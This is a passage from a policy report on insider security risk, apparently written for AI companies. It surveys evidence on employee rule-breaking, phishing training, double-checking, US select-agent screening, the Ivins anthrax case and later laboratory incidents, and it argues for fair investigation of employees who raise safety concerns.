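Any programme for detecting insiders gives a company a respectable way to remove people it finds inconvenient. OpenAI described the October dismissals as a "breach of trust", which is close to Martin and Mercer's definition of an insider. An employer that decides for itself what counts as betrayal can make almost any critic fit that definition.

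Staff may keep quiet if they merely suspect that a colleague was fired for raising concerns. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said it fired her for sex discrimination against a male colleague, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues pointed out that almost nobody can prove such a dismissal was retaliation, and that coworkers decide for themselves why it happened. Wang made the same complaint in October, writing that employees who raise concerns "could be next, without being told why".

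This damages security as well as fairness. Suppose five employees notice a dangerous fault, and each independently has a 20% chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one does is 67%. If a colleague's dismissal halves each person's chance of reporting, that falls to 41%. The company would also lose warnings about other insiders, since people who fear the security team are unlikely to share their suspicions with it.

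This does not mean that critics should be immune from ordinary rules. A safety researcher can raise a valid concern and also mishandle a secret file, and OpenAI may turn out to be right about all three people it dismissed in October. SB 53 gives courts a way to handle such mixed cases. The employee must first show that a protected report contributed to the dismissal. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed the person anyway for legitimate reasons.

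Companies could reduce such disputes by changing how they investigate. A case should begin with a specific act, such as a copied file or a forbidden connection, never with a person's opinions or their signature on a letter. The employee should receive the allegation in writing. If they have recently raised a safety concern, someone outside their chain of management should check whether the company has treated similar breaches by other staff the same way. For example, if ten people kept access to an inbox they no longer needed and the company fired only the one who had spoken up, the reviewer should ask why.

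A malicious insider could try to abuse these protections by filing a complaint just before an investigation begins. The company can still protect itself by deciding access and employment separately. It can suspend someone's access to the weights within minutes on modest evidence, while continuing to pay them and leaving the reporting channel open. Losing access can be a punishment, particularly for a researcher who cannot work without it, so the suspension needs a short time limit and a reviewer who can lift it.

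## Surveys and experiments on why employees break security rules

Most rule-breaking at work is more ordinary than newsworthy disputes like those at OpenAI. Researchers have studied it by asking employees to keep diaries, sending them fake phishing emails, leaving USB drives for people to find, and watching nurses check each other's work. None of these studies took place at an AI company, but unlike case reports, they show how often people break rules when nothing goes wrong.

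### What employees say about their motives

For *The Cybersecurity Costs of Employee Stress* (2022), Posey and Shoss asked more than 330 remote workers from many industries to report their stress and any breaches of security policy over ten working days. In that time, 67% admitted to at least one breach. On average, people broke policy in one of every 20 tasks.

In 85% of cases where people knowingly broke a rule, they did it to do their own job better, to get something they needed or to help someone else get work done. In 3% of cases, they wanted to cause harm. Most of the rule-breakers were careless insiders, because they took a shortcut without objecting to the rule itself. The remaining 12% or so could include some contrarians.

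The breaches must have clustered in certain people or on certain bad days, unless people did only about two tasks a day. If everyone had done five tasks a day, with the same 5% chance of breaking policy on each, only about 8% of people would have finished the ten days without a breach, but 33% did.

Stress explains some of the clustering, since people were more likely to break rules knowingly on days when they felt more stressed. The security policy itself was one source of stress. People broke rules more when they worried that following them would slow their work or make them feel watched, although the link with feeling watched was only marginally significant in the full analysis.

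One weakness of the diaries is that people had to report on themselves. They could not report mistakes they had not noticed, and anyone who had stolen data had a good reason to lie. If people hid nine in ten of their malicious breaches and none of the others, the true malicious share would be about 24%, rather than the reported 3%. Well-meant breaches would still be the majority, but malicious ones would no longer look negligible.

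The study also took place during the pandemic, when home life put unusual pressure on work. Remote workers may also be more careful than office staff. The Conversation's *Remote workers are more aware of cybersecurity risks than in-office employees* described a study in which remote workers took more precautions, perhaps because office staff expect their employer to protect them.

### The excuses that go with breaking a rule

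*Neutralization* (Siponen and Vance, 2010) tested a theory from criminology that people break rules more easily when they have an excuse that removes the guilt. Employees read short stories about a manager who breaks a security policy. In one, the manager copies a customer database onto an unencrypted USB drive to work while travelling. The employees estimated how likely they were to do the same and said how much they agreed with various excuses.

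The table gives the correlation between accepting each excuse and being willing to break the rule. A correlation of 0 means no link, and 1 means a perfect link.

| Excuse | What a person who accepts it believes | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Loyalty to something more important | Breaking the policy is all right if it gets the job done | 0.66 |
| Necessity | It is all right under a tight deadline | 0.57 |
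| Good record | My hard work makes up for an occasional breach | 0.55 |
| No harm | It is all right if nobody suffers | 0.53 |
| Bad rule | Breaking an unreasonable or slow policy is less wrong | 0.45 |
| No responsibility | It is all right if I am unsure what the policy is | 0.34 |

The expectation of punishment had a much weaker link, at about −0.3, even though in two of the stories the company had recently reprimanded someone for the same thing. An engineer who pastes confidential code into an outside chatbot to meet a deadline could use either of the first two excuses.

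The "bad rule" excuse is closest to a contrarian's reasoning, and it predicted willingness to break rules less well than the excuse of needing to get the job done. We shouldn't make too much of the difference, because people who accepted one excuse tended to accept the others.

This method also measures what people say they would do in a story rather than what they do at work. The same questionnaire measured both excuses and intentions, so someone who already meant to break the rule may have agreed with any excuse for it. The sample was fairly broad, though. In *Why do employees violate IS security policies?*, Vance (2010) surveyed 1,423 professionals at seven organisations across three studies, one of them on this theory.

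Punishment may matter more when it is severe. Trinkle, Warkentin and colleagues (2021), in *High-Risk Deviant Decisions*, gave future auditors a story in which someone alters records to hide a security problem, an act that could end an auditor's career. The threat of punishment made people less willing to do it. Some still excused it, for example by arguing that a supervisor had pressured them. Similarly, in one of Siponen and Vance's stories, a manager leaves her computer unlocked because her own boss told her to, so a survey that counts this as an employee's breach may be counting a case of following orders.

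Fear of an attack may also motivate employees better than appeals to duty. Route Fifty's *What motivates remote workers to protect IT assets?* (2023) described a Washington State University study that compared the two and found fear more effective, especially for people whose jobs had nothing to do with IT security. This conflicts somewhat with the idea that warnings achieve little, though people motivated by a warning may still forget it when they are busy.

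### Curiosity and found USB drives

Surveys depend on people knowing their own motives and admitting them. *Users Really Do Plug in USB Drives They Find*, by Tischer, Durumeric and colleagues, compares what people said with what they did. In April 2015, the researchers left 297 USB drives around a university campus in Illinois. The drives held files that notified the researchers when someone opened them.

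People took 290 of the drives and opened files on 135 of them, or 45%. They may have plugged in others without opening any files. Someone connected the first drive within six minutes.

In a follow-up survey, 68% of respondents said they had wanted to find the owner and 18% said they were curious. Several kinds of drive held both a résumé, which would identify the owner, and holiday photos, which probably would not. Nearly half of the finders nonetheless opened a photo first. Tischer and colleagues suspect that people began with good intentions and then became curious.

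People opened files on 50% of the drives labelled "confidential" and 45% of the unlabelled ones, a gap that could easily be chance. The figure fell to 29% for drives with a return address, perhaps because people who wanted to return them could do so without opening any files. That drop was also not statistically significant by the usual standard, but it suggests that some people will take a safe option if they have one.

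Technical knowledge did not seem to protect anyone. The finders scored about the same as their peers on a standard measure of security habits. A few thought about the risk and used a university computer to protect their own.

The experiment is limited evidence about insiders. Only 58 of the 135 finders agreed to share details, and those who felt embarrassed may have refused. Picking up a lost drive on a campus also differs from breaking a rule at a secure site. The finders came across the drives by chance, whereas the Discord group that reached Claude Mythos Preview had gone looking for unreleased models.

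### Security training

The best evidence on training comes from a 2023 trial of 19,789 employees at UC San Diego Health, a large American medical centre. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, by Ho, Mirian and colleagues, analyses the results. Phishing emails try to trick people into opening a harmful link or giving away a password. Each employee received one fake phishing email a month for eight months.

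The hospital randomly divided staff into five groups. When people in four of the groups clicked the link in a fake email, they saw one of four kinds of training page. People in the fifth group saw only an error message.

Trained staff clicked phishing links 1.7 percentage points less often than untrained staff. The choice of email mattered far more. A fake password reset fooled 1.8% of recipients, and a fake change to the vacation policy fooled 30.8%. Training made almost no difference to how many people fell for the vacation email, which is the kind a serious attacker would want to send.

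A gain of this size does little to protect a group. If an email fools 10% of untrained people and 8.3% of trained ones, the chance that at least one person in a team of 50 clicks is 99.5% without training and 98.7% with it.

The effect was small partly because people barely looked at the training. More than half of the sessions ended within ten seconds, and people completed only 24% of them. This kind of training also reaches only those who click. Only a small minority of staff clicked in any one month, yet 56% clicked at least once during the trial.

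People who finished an interactive lesson were about 19% less likely to click later, but they chose to finish it and may already have been more careful. That explanation fits the plain web pages less well, because people who finished those did not improve. People who finished several plain lessons did worse, perhaps partly because only people who keep clicking get several lessons.

Ho and colleagues also found no link between clicking and the time since a person's annual security course, and concluded that the course offered little protection. But every employee had to take it, so the study had no untrained group for comparison. A course with a small but permanent benefit would produce the same result. Earlier studies make a permanent benefit unlikely, since people's scores on security quizzes usually fell back within months.

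Training may also do harm. Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun (2021), in *Phishing in Organizations*, studied about 14,000 employees of one company for 15 months and found that showing people a training page after they failed a phishing test did not help. In the group that saw the page, 801 people clicked on two or more emails, compared with 647 in the group that did not. Some may have thought the page meant that the company had protected them from a real attack.

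The same team's next study, *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024), was slightly more encouraging. Training led to small improvements, but an email that warned of consequences for failing another test worked just as well. The main benefit may therefore come from the reminder rather than the lesson. In interviews with 25 employees, the team also found that the practice could cause misunderstandings and overconfidence.

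Older laboratory studies found much larger benefits from training. Ho and colleagues think this is because laboratory volunteers pay attention, and in one study they spent 15 minutes on the material. They also cite a survey of 7,089 Korean organisations in which those that spent more time on training had fewer security incidents. But an organisation that spends heavily on training probably spends heavily on other defences too.

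The San Diego trial measured how many people clicked but not how quickly people reported a suspicious email. A single fast report can help a security team protect everyone else, so training that produced more reports could be worthwhile even if just as many people clicked.

### Whether a second person catches mistakes

A two-person rule reduces risk only as far as the second person pays attention. Hospitals have tested this, since many require two nurses to check a drug before a patient receives it. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (Koyama et al., 2019) reviewed 13 studies and found too little evidence to conclude that two checks are better than one. Only three of the studies were of good quality, and only one of those linked double-checking to fewer errors.

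*Oncology nurses’ beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* cites an older comparison that found 2.12 errors per 1,000 doses when two nurses checked and 2.98 when one did. At that rate, nurses would have to make about 1,160 second checks to prevent one error. The researchers who did the comparison doubted that such a small effect mattered to patients. The same effort might be well worth it for a file that nobody can get back once it has been sent out.

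Many second checks are not independent. Observers at a children's hospital in Sydney watched nurses give 3,563 doses that required an independent double-check, in which each nurse works out the answer separately. The nurses did this for 36 doses, or 1%. For 92.5% of the doses, one nurse told the other something about the answer first. Nurses made about 72 errors per 100 doses with a second check and 71 without a complete one.

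Second checks appeared to reduce errors when nurses chose to ask for them. For drugs that did not require a second check, nurses made 29 errors per 100 doses when they asked for one anyway and 37 when they did not. They may have asked when they felt unsure, which is when a colleague is most useful. Neither comparison was randomised, so differences between the drugs or the nurses could explain some of the results.

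A trial published in March 2026, *Is independent double checking superior to single checking*, dealt with both problems. It put 82 nurses through simulated drug rounds with deliberate errors and made sure the double-checks were independent. Pairs of nurses caught 77.7% of the errors, compared with 66.3% for nurses checking alone.

Pairs of nurses missed 22% of errors, compared with 33.7% for nurses checking alone. If each nurse in a pair worked as hard as one checking alone, and they failed independently, both would miss only about 11%. Some errors are probably hard for anyone to see, and some nurses also made less effort in a pair. Early-career nurses caught about 26% more errors when they checked alone than when they were the first of two checkers. Sagan predicted this kind of shirking among guards, and the experiment measured it in nurses.

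Only experienced nurses caught more errors in pairs (82.5%) than alone (63.2%). Nurses with less than five years' experience caught 67% in pairs and 73% alone, a difference that could be due to chance. Double-checking also took about five minutes longer for each set of drugs. The nurses knew they were in a simulation, so they may have been more alert than on a real ward.

*Nurses' Adherence to Double-Checking* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 14 studies on why nurses skip the second check or do it badly. Common reasons were interruptions, a heavy workload, a lack of free colleagues and a belief that the check was unnecessary. Junior nurses may also hesitate to question a senior colleague. An AI company could have the same problem if it asks a new engineer to approve a request from a famous researcher.

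### Changing the work or urging people to take care

The diary study, the excuse surveys and the nursing research all found that people break rules mostly to get work done, and that time pressure makes this more likely. In the USB experiment, people who found the drives acted more out of helpfulness and curiosity than because of workload, but few of them seem to have meant harm either.

Few studies directly compare changing the system with urging employees to follow the rules, so it is harder to show that changing the system works better. Ho and colleagues recommend technical measures, such as password managers that fill in a password only on the correct website. Their trial showed that training did little, which makes these measures more attractive, but it did not test them.

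Evidence from hospitals is more direct. *Assessing the Effectiveness of Interventions Implemented by Nurses* cites two high-quality Australian studies in which electronic medication systems modestly reduced errors. *Tackling medication errors* reports that computerised prescribing with automatic warnings also reduces errors. But it finds that education makes doctors prescribe more accurately too, so teaching can work when people use a skill every day and want to improve it.

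A mandatory double-check is also a change to the system, but its results are often disappointing because it adds a task to a busy shift, and people rush through it. A password manager, by contrast, removes a task. The more useful distinction may therefore be between measures that make the safe action easier and those that require more effort from tired people.

### How definitions change the insider share of breaches

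Claims that insiders cause most security breaches are common. The conference paper *Neutralization Tendencies in Information Systems Security Violation* puts the share at over half, but that figure includes every breach due "directly or indirectly" to employees' poor security practices, and almost any breach can qualify as an indirect result.

Suppose investigators look into 100 breaches. In 3, an employee stole data. In 12, an employee made a mistake, such as leaving a database open. In 16, an outsider tricked an employee with a phishing email. In 25, an outsider used a password that an employee had also used elsewhere. In the other 44, an outsider exploited a software flaw that the company had not fixed. The 16 matches the share IBM gave for phishing in 2023, according to Ho and colleagues, and the other numbers are invented.

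| What counts as an insider breach | Share |
|---|---|
| An employee meant harm | 3% |
| An employee meant harm or made a mistake without an outsider's involvement | 15% |
| The same, plus phishing | 31% |
| The same, plus reused passwords | 56% |
| Any breach that an employee could have prevented | Up to 100% |

All five figures describe the same 100 breaches. A phishing breach involves both an outside attacker and a careless insider, so the insider share and the outsider share can add up to more than 100%.

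Companies that sell training or monitoring benefit from the wider definitions, and Ho and colleagues describe phishing training as a multi-billion-dollar industry. A vendor's figure may still be right, but it helps to check what it counts before using it. The share of breaches also leaves out severity, and one theft of model weights could matter more than the other 99 breaches in a hundred combined.

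Even a careful study can support very different headlines. A writer could accurately summarize Posey and Shoss's results as "two-thirds of staff break security rules", "staff follow the rules in 95% of tasks" or "only 3% of violations are malicious", and a company would respond differently to each.

### Why AI researchers may differ

AI researchers face some of the conditions that lead office workers to break rules, including deadlines and security procedures that slow down their work. Their technical skill may not make them more careful, if the USB experiment is a guide, and it gives them more ways around inconvenient controls. An engineer who dislikes a network restriction, unlike an accountant, may be able to change it.

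AI researchers may have more varied motives for breaking rules than ordinary office workers do. Few people have moral convictions about locking a computer screen, but some AI researchers believe that a model is dangerous, or that the public should have it. Surveys about everyday office rules would miss most such contrarians, so we can learn little about them from the low rank of the "bad rule" excuse.

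Punishment may also affect them differently. Losing a licence ends an auditor's career, but a researcher whose skills are scarce may quickly find another job. Someone with valuable shares in the company, though, has a lot to lose by being dismissed.

The attackers differ as well. The hospital's phishing emails came from a standard library of templates, while an intelligence service that wanted a model's weights could study one researcher for months and write a message for that person alone. The trial's click rates may therefore underestimate how often staff at an AI company would click.

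The rates in these studies apply to minor rules. Posey and Shoss's rate of one breach in every 20 tasks concerned everyday office security, so it is not an estimate of the chance that a researcher copies model weights. It is more relevant to small steps that weaken containment, such as approving a change without reading it or leaving a test connection open overnight.

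## Biosecurity: screening and supervising people who handle dangerous pathogens

Laboratories that hold anthrax or Ebola have to guard against both the minor rule-breaking measured in studies of office workers and much rarer, more serious acts. The US government has screened and supervised their staff since 2003.

The Federal Select Agent Program regulates select agents, the pathogens and toxins whose possession the US government restricts and registers. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS) run the programme together and publish its results every year.

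### How the programme works

A laboratory must register before it can hold a select agent. It lists the agents, the rooms, the planned work and everyone who will have access, and inspectors visit before approving a new laboratory. According to the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, a registration covers one physical location and lasts at most three years. Each laboratory also appoints a "responsible official", who must have the authority to enforce the rules and be present at the site.

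The laboratory decides who has a legitimate need for access and sends their names to the government, as the U.S. Code requires. The FBI then assesses the security risk of each person through an electronic search of records, with no interview or psychological test. The regulations define access broadly, so a person who could get hold of an agent needs approval even if their job never involves touching it.

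The U.S. Code bars anyone who:

- is under indictment for, or has a conviction for, a crime punishable by more than a year in prison
- is a fugitive from justice
- uses controlled drugs unlawfully
- is in the United States unlawfully
- has a formal ruling of mental incapacity against them, or a past committal to a mental institution
- is a national of a country that the US lists as a sponsor of terrorism, unless they are a permanent US resident, or acts for such a country
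- has a dishonourable discharge from the US armed forces
- belongs to or acts for a terrorist organisation

The government can also refuse someone whom a law enforcement or intelligence agency reasonably suspects of terrorism or of working for a foreign power. Approval lasts up to three years, after which the person must apply again.

Stricter rules apply to Tier 1 agents, which pose the greatest risk of deliberate misuse and mass casualties. They include anthrax, Ebola, plague and smallpox. *Possession, Use, and Transfer of Select Agents and Toxins* (2012), a federal rule published in the Federal Register, created this tier. Before giving anyone access to a Tier 1 agent, the laboratory must itself assess whether the person is suitable, in addition to the FBI's check. Each laboratory writes its own procedure, and the Federal Select Agent Program's *Suitability Assessment Program Guidance*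 suggests using criminal, work and education records that the employer may already hold.

The assessment continues as long as the person has access. Staff must report worrying behaviour by colleagues and any problems of their own that could affect their work. The Federal Select Agent Program's examples of people this should catch include someone whom an outsider has coerced or manipulated, and someone who misuses an agent after a major life change. Laboratories must also brief Tier 1 staff every year on how to recognise and report suspicious behaviour.

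People are more likely to report their own problems if doing so will not end their careers. The Federal Select Agent Program therefore encourages laboratories to let staff give up Tier 1 access temporarily, for example during a long illness. The laboratory does not have to tell the government when this happens. Staff with Tier 1 access must join an occupational health programme, but the Program's *FAQ* notes that the regulations do not specifically require laboratories to keep monitoring staff members' medication or medical problems.

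A Tier 1 laboratory also needs at least three security barriers and an alarm system covering any area where nobody is present. Guards or police must be able to arrive within 15 minutes, or the barriers must delay an intruder until they arrive. Only people with specific approval may enter outside normal hours. Anyone who works unescorted with smallpox also needs a Top Secret clearance. The regulations do not impose a two-person rule, even for Tier 1 agents.

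Laboratories must keep an inventory of everything in long-term storage and record who moved each item and when. They must recount the affected stock whenever a collection moves, a lead scientist arrives or leaves, or something goes missing. Inspectors can arrive without notice and copy any relevant record.

A laboratory must immediately report any theft, loss or release of an agent. A loss means the laboratory cannot account for the agent. A release means the agent got past the main containment barriers or a worker may have been exposed to it, for example through a needlestick or an animal bite. Staff can also report concerns anonymously to government inspectors general, whose telephone numbers the laboratory must give them.

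### The figures for 2024

The latest annual report covers 2024.

| Measure | Number |
|---|---|
| Registered organisations | 230 |
| People with approved access at the end of the year | 8,902 |
| Approvals during the year, including renewals | 4,210 |
| People refused as "restricted persons" | 18 |
| Inspections | 196 |
| Reported thefts | 0 |
| Reported losses | 9 |
| Reported releases | 273 |

The FBI's check led to 18 refusals, about one for every 234 approvals. Seven of the people refused were in the country unlawfully, six had serious criminal convictions, three used drugs unlawfully, one was under indictment and one had a ruling of mental incapacity. Four people appealed, and all lost. Yearly refusals ranged from 10 to 30 between 2015 and 2023.

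None of the nine losses appears to have put a pathogen in the wrong hands. The laboratory recovered the material in one case, and the Federal Select Agent Program attributed the other eight to poor record keeping. A typical error was to use up or destroy a sample without updating the inventory.

Releases were far more common, but 190 of the 273 reports came from unregistered laboratories outside the screening system, such as hospital laboratories that found a select agent in a patient's sample. These laboratories also accounted for 876 of the 945 people who received medical checks or treatment afterwards, and nobody fell ill.

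Registered laboratories reported 83 releases, or one for every 107 people with approved access. The absence of reported thefts is encouraging, but it does not rule out some risk. If each of the 8,902 people had a 0.034% chance of stealing an agent in a given year, a year without a theft would still have a 5% chance of occurring. This calculation also assumes that somebody would notice a theft, which is doubtful because a thief could leave every vial on the shelf and grow a new supply from a tiny sample.

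### Bruce Ivins and the anthrax letters

In September and October 2001, someone mailed letters containing anthrax spores to journalists and two US senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. In August 2008 the FBI named Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist at the Army's infectious disease laboratory at Fort Detrick in Maryland, as the sole culprit. Ivins had died by suicide the week before, as prosecutors were preparing to charge him, so the case never went to trial.

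If the FBI was right, Ivins was a malicious insider. Investigators suggested he wanted to revive interest in an anthrax vaccine programme he had spent years on. They also pointed to the long hours he spent alone in the laboratory at night shortly before the letters were posted.

There had been warning signs for decades. Ivins was obsessed with a college sorority, broke into its houses, and stole a research notebook from a scientist who had belonged to it. In 2000 he described paranoid and delusional thoughts in emails to a colleague, and told a counsellor about a plan to poison a young woman. After the attacks he twice tested and cleaned parts of his workplace for stray anthrax without telling his superiors, later explaining that he had not wanted to raise a false alarm. The Army investigated these incidents in 2002, but he kept his access to dangerous pathogens until November 2007.

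A federal judge authorised a panel of psychiatrists and other specialists to study Ivins's psychiatric records. The *Report of the Expert Behavioral Analysis Panel*, released in 2011, concluded that his history should have disqualified him from a security clearance, and that the Army could have discovered it before hiring him if it had looked. The panel also thought the records supported the FBI's conclusion that he was guilty.

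The panel judged with hindsight and never met Ivins, and its chairman, Gregory Saathoff, had been a consultant to the FBI. But its criticism of the Army does not depend on who sent the letters, because someone who burgles houses and talks about poisoning people should not handle anthrax unsupervised.

The scientific evidence against Ivins is weaker than the FBI first implied. Spores in the letters had four unusual genetic variants. The FBI collected more than 1,000 anthrax samples from laboratories, found all four variants in eight of them, and traced all eight to a flask that Ivins looked after. In 2011 a committee of the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, agreed that the results were consistent with this origin, but concluded that the science alone could not establish where the spores came from, partly because similar variants might have arisen separately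 in another batch. In 2014 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, criticised how the genetic tests had been validated.

The Justice Department replied that its case had never rested on the science alone. But other people had access to the flask, and the department relied on circumstantial evidence to rule them out. Henry Heine, a former colleague of Ivins, argued that Ivins could not have produced so many spores in that laboratory without anyone noticing.

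The FBI's present records check probably would not have stopped Ivins. Congress created the list of restricted persons on October 26, 2001, about two weeks after the last known letters were posted. Ivins held approval under the new system for several years because he had not been convicted, dishonourably discharged or, until the last weeks of his life, committed to a mental institution. The Tier 1 suitability assessment would have been more likely to stop him, but only if the laboratory had asked for his medical history or colleagues had reported what they knew.

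### Why two expert panels rejected a national reliability programme

After the FBI named Ivins, some officials wanted pathogen laboratories to adopt rules closer to those of the personnel reliability programmes for people who handle nuclear weapons. Under these programmes, supervisors and medical staff continually judge whether each person is fit for the work, using background investigations, medical records and drug tests. One option was to add psychological screening for scientists.

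In 2009, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) advised against this in *Enhancing Personnel Reliability among Individuals with Access to Select Agents*, as did a National Research Council committee led by the microbiologist Rita Colwell in *Responsible Research with Biological Select Agents and Toxins*.

Their main objection was that nobody had shown such a programme would identify dangerous scientists. This is difficult when the base rate, the share of dangerous people in the whole group being screened, is low. Suppose five of today's 8,902 approved people were dangerous, and a personality test flagged 80% of dangerous people and 5% of harmless ones. It would find four of the five and wrongly flag about 445 others. An employer could not remove all 449 without severely disrupting the laboratories, and could not tell from the test which four were dangerous.

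The NSABB also worried that good researchers might switch to other subjects, as they usually can, to avoid intrusive questions about their private lives. The country would then have fewer people working on vaccines and treatments for the most dangerous diseases.

Medical screening can also discourage people from getting help. In a federal survey in 2020, about one in five American adults had received mental health treatment in the previous year. At that rate, about 1,800 of the 8,902 people with access would have had treatment, nearly all of them harmless. If they expected to lose their jobs for getting treatment, some would avoid it or hide it.

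Both groups preferred to rely on each laboratory's managers and staff. They wanted managers to check references properly, train staff in their responsibilities, watch for changes in behaviour and make it normal to raise concerns about colleagues. They also wanted the government to concentrate its strictest rules on the most dangerous agents. The National Research Council committee recommended a broader appeals process, so that officials could consider the circumstances of an old conviction.

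The committee was also sceptical about counting vials. It argued that a correct count gives a false sense of security, because a few cells can grow into a new stock, and that controlling who can reach the material works better. Counting can still expose poor record-keeping. In 2009 the Army's laboratory at Fort Detrick suspended most of its research to check its stock and found more than 9,000 vials that were not in its database.

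The Ivins case is the best argument against relying on local managers and colleagues, who had years to notice his behaviour, because that approach failed. But the behavioural panel based its criticism on things he had done and said, most of which were in records the Army could have requested. This supports a thorough check of past conduct more than a personality test.

A 2010 executive order called for security measures that would limit harm to legitimate research, and the 2012 rule that followed was a compromise. It made suitability assessments compulsory for people with access to Tier 1 agents, but each laboratory designs its own, and the regulations do not require a personality test. This makes the system cheaper and easier to adapt, but it also allows a careless laboratory to write a weak procedure.

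### Accidents by approved staff

Most known failures at pathogen laboratories since 2003 have involved careless insiders whose backgrounds gave no cause for concern.

In 2006 a worker at Texas A&M University caught brucellosis, a bacterial disease, while cleaning equipment. The university did not report the infection until the following year, after a campaign group had requested its records. The CDC suspended the university's work with select agents, and the university later paid a $1 million penalty. The accident was fairly ordinary, but the decision not to report it was a more serious failure because it kept inspectors away for a year.

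The CDC had its own accident in June 2014. Scientists at one of its high-security laboratories in Atlanta treated anthrax samples to kill them, saw no growth after a day, and sent them to laboratories with much lighter protection. About a week later, a colleague noticed bacteria growing on a plate left over from the test. Dozens of staff might have been exposed, and many took antibiotics, but none fell ill. The CDC's *Report on the Potential Exposure to Anthrax* found that the scientists had no approved written plan and had used a method not shown to work on anthrax. They had also used a dangerous strain when a harmless one would have done.

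While investigating, the CDC's leaders learned that another of its laboratories had accidentally contaminated a mild flu virus with a deadly strain of bird flu and sent it to a government poultry laboratory. The recipients noticed the problem in May, but the CDC's senior managers didn't hear about it for more than six weeks. As with the message board at OpenAI, some employees knew about the problem long before the people who could have acted on it.

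On July 1, 2014, scientists clearing out a storage room on the National Institutes of Health (NIH) campus in Maryland found six vials of smallpox, apparently from the 1950s. Tests showed live virus in two of them. By international agreement, only two laboratories in the world, neither of them in Maryland, are supposed to hold smallpox. Guards, fences and clearances could not protect the vials because nobody knew they were there. US agencies have since proposed a standard form for reporting unexpected discoveries of select agents, according to *Centers for Disease Control and Prevention Proposes Enhanced Reporting*.

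The largest of these failures became public in May 2015, when a company in Maryland found live anthrax in a sample that was supposed to be dead. The sample came from Dugway Proving Ground, an Army site in Utah that had been sending out such samples for more than a decade. Nearly 200 laboratories, some of them abroad, had received samples from suspect batches, either directly or through another laboratory. When the Defense Department tested Dugway's remaining stock, about half of the batches contained live spores.

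The department's first review put much of the blame on the lack of good scientific standards for killing spores and checking that they were dead. An Army investigation found no single cause but was harsher on the staff and their commanders. It criticised a culture of complacency and recommended that the Army hold 12 people accountable. Both explanations are plausible, because Dugway used a weak procedure for years and its staff had plenty of time to discover the weakness.

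In each case from 2014 and 2015, people handled a live pathogen outside the containment barriers, in a place where they thought there was none. Regulators responded in 2017 by changing the rules for killing pathogens. A laboratory must now prove that its method works and test the results. A lead scientist must sign a certificate that travels with the sample, and the responsible official must investigate any failure.

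### The tampering at Fort Detrick in 2025

In late April 2025 the government stopped work at the Integrated Research Facility, an NIH laboratory at Fort Detrick that studies Ebola and other deadly viruses. An official at the Department of Health and Human Services confirmed the pause in Fox News' *HHS halts work at high-risk infectious disease lab following repeated safety violations*.

The reported cause was sabotage. NIH director Jay Bhattacharya said a contractor had endangered a colleague over a "personal dispute", according to The Blaze's *Vindictive researcher at high-security NIH lab risked deadly outbreak over petty dispute*. An unnamed official had told Fox News that the contractor poked holes in the colleague's protective equipment after a lovers' quarrel. Members of Congress repeated this account in a letter published by Capitol Releases. They added that the FBI was investigating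 and that Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. had testified on May 14 that a contractor might have been exposed to Ebola.

Senior officials have confirmed the pause, the FBI's involvement and the allegation of deliberate damage, but the details are less certain. The Blaze described one incident in early March, while The DisInformation Chronicle, an independent newsletter, reported several in which the contractor cut holes in a colleague's suit. The reported motive comes from an anonymous official. None of these accounts is based on a court's findings or a published investigation. In March 2026 the Office of Senator Van Hollen (2026) released another letter in which members of Congress still asked about the laboratory's status and future.

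If the allegation is true, the contractor was a malicious insider. Ebola is a Tier 1 agent, so a contractor with access to it should have passed both the FBI's check and a suitability assessment. A records check could not have predicted a quarrel between two colleagues. Someone at work might have noticed the quarrel, and either the reporting system missed it or the laboratory was slow to respond. Bhattacharya said he did not hear about the tampering when it happened. Inspecting a suit before each use is more dependable because it can find a hole regardless of who made it or whether they meant to.

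### What screening, reporting and physical design prevented

The table compares what the FBI's records check could have done in these cases with other measures.

| Case | Type of insider | Would the records check have excluded them? | What did help or could have helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax letters (2001) | Malicious, if Ivins was responsible | Very unlikely | A fuller background check; reports from colleagues; a second person in the laboratory at night |
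| Texas A&M (2006) | Careless | No | Prompt reporting |
| CDC anthrax (2014) | Careless | No | A proven method and a longer test |
| Smallpox vials (found in 2014) | Unknown | No | A search of old storage rooms |
| Dugway (2015) | Careless | No | Better testing before shipment |
| Fort Detrick (2025) | Malicious, if the reports are right | Apparently not | Reports from colleagues; suit inspections |

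The comparison leaves out any incidents that screening prevented. We cannot observe what the people rejected by the FBI would have done, or how many others did not apply because they expected to fail. The check is also cheap, and giving anthrax to a member of a terrorist organisation would be hard to defend.

Even on generous assumptions, though, the refusals probably prevent few thefts. Suppose each of the 18 people refused in 2024 had about a 0.34% chance of stealing an agent in a given year, ten times the highest plausible figure for approved staff. Refusing them would then prevent an average of 0.06 thefts over the following year. The full benefit is larger because refusals accumulate, but seven of the 18 were refused over their immigration status rather than anything they had done in a laboratory.

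The benefits of reporting are easier to see. After 224 of the releases in 2024, workers received medical checks or treatment early enough to help. Some would have stayed healthy anyway, so we do not know how many illnesses this prevented. Reports also let regulators find a faulty method before other laboratories copy it. At Dugway, one customer's report exposed a problem the Army had missed for years.

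Physical design works even when nobody reports anything. In one of the 14 security matters that the programme passed to the FBI in 2024, a trespasser got onto a laboratory's site but not into the area with select agents. Laboratories and regulators agreed that 42 of that year's releases carried little or no risk of exposure. Inspections can find a weakness even earlier. In 2019, the CDC halted work at the Army's Fort Detrick laboratory over safety lapses, although according to a spokesperson no pathogen had been found outside the authorised areas (Williams, *CDC Shuts Down Army Lab’s Disease Research*).

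These measures depend on one another. A barrier is useless if staff carry a live sample past it because they think the sample is dead, and an inspector may not learn about an infection that a university does not report. Staff also rarely use the anonymous channel. The inspectors general received one report in 2024 and no more than five in any year since 2015, from a workforce of thousands. Staff may have few concerns or raise them with their managers, but they may also be afraid to complain.

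The CDC has a conflict of interest because it helps to run the programme and also runs laboratories that the programme covers. For this reason, APHIS inspects the CDC's laboratories. Even so, the GAO criticised the programme's lack of independent oversight in 2017, according to The Scientist's *Security Lapses in Handling of Deadly Pathogens*.

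## Intelligence agencies: clearances, monitoring and the leaks that still happened

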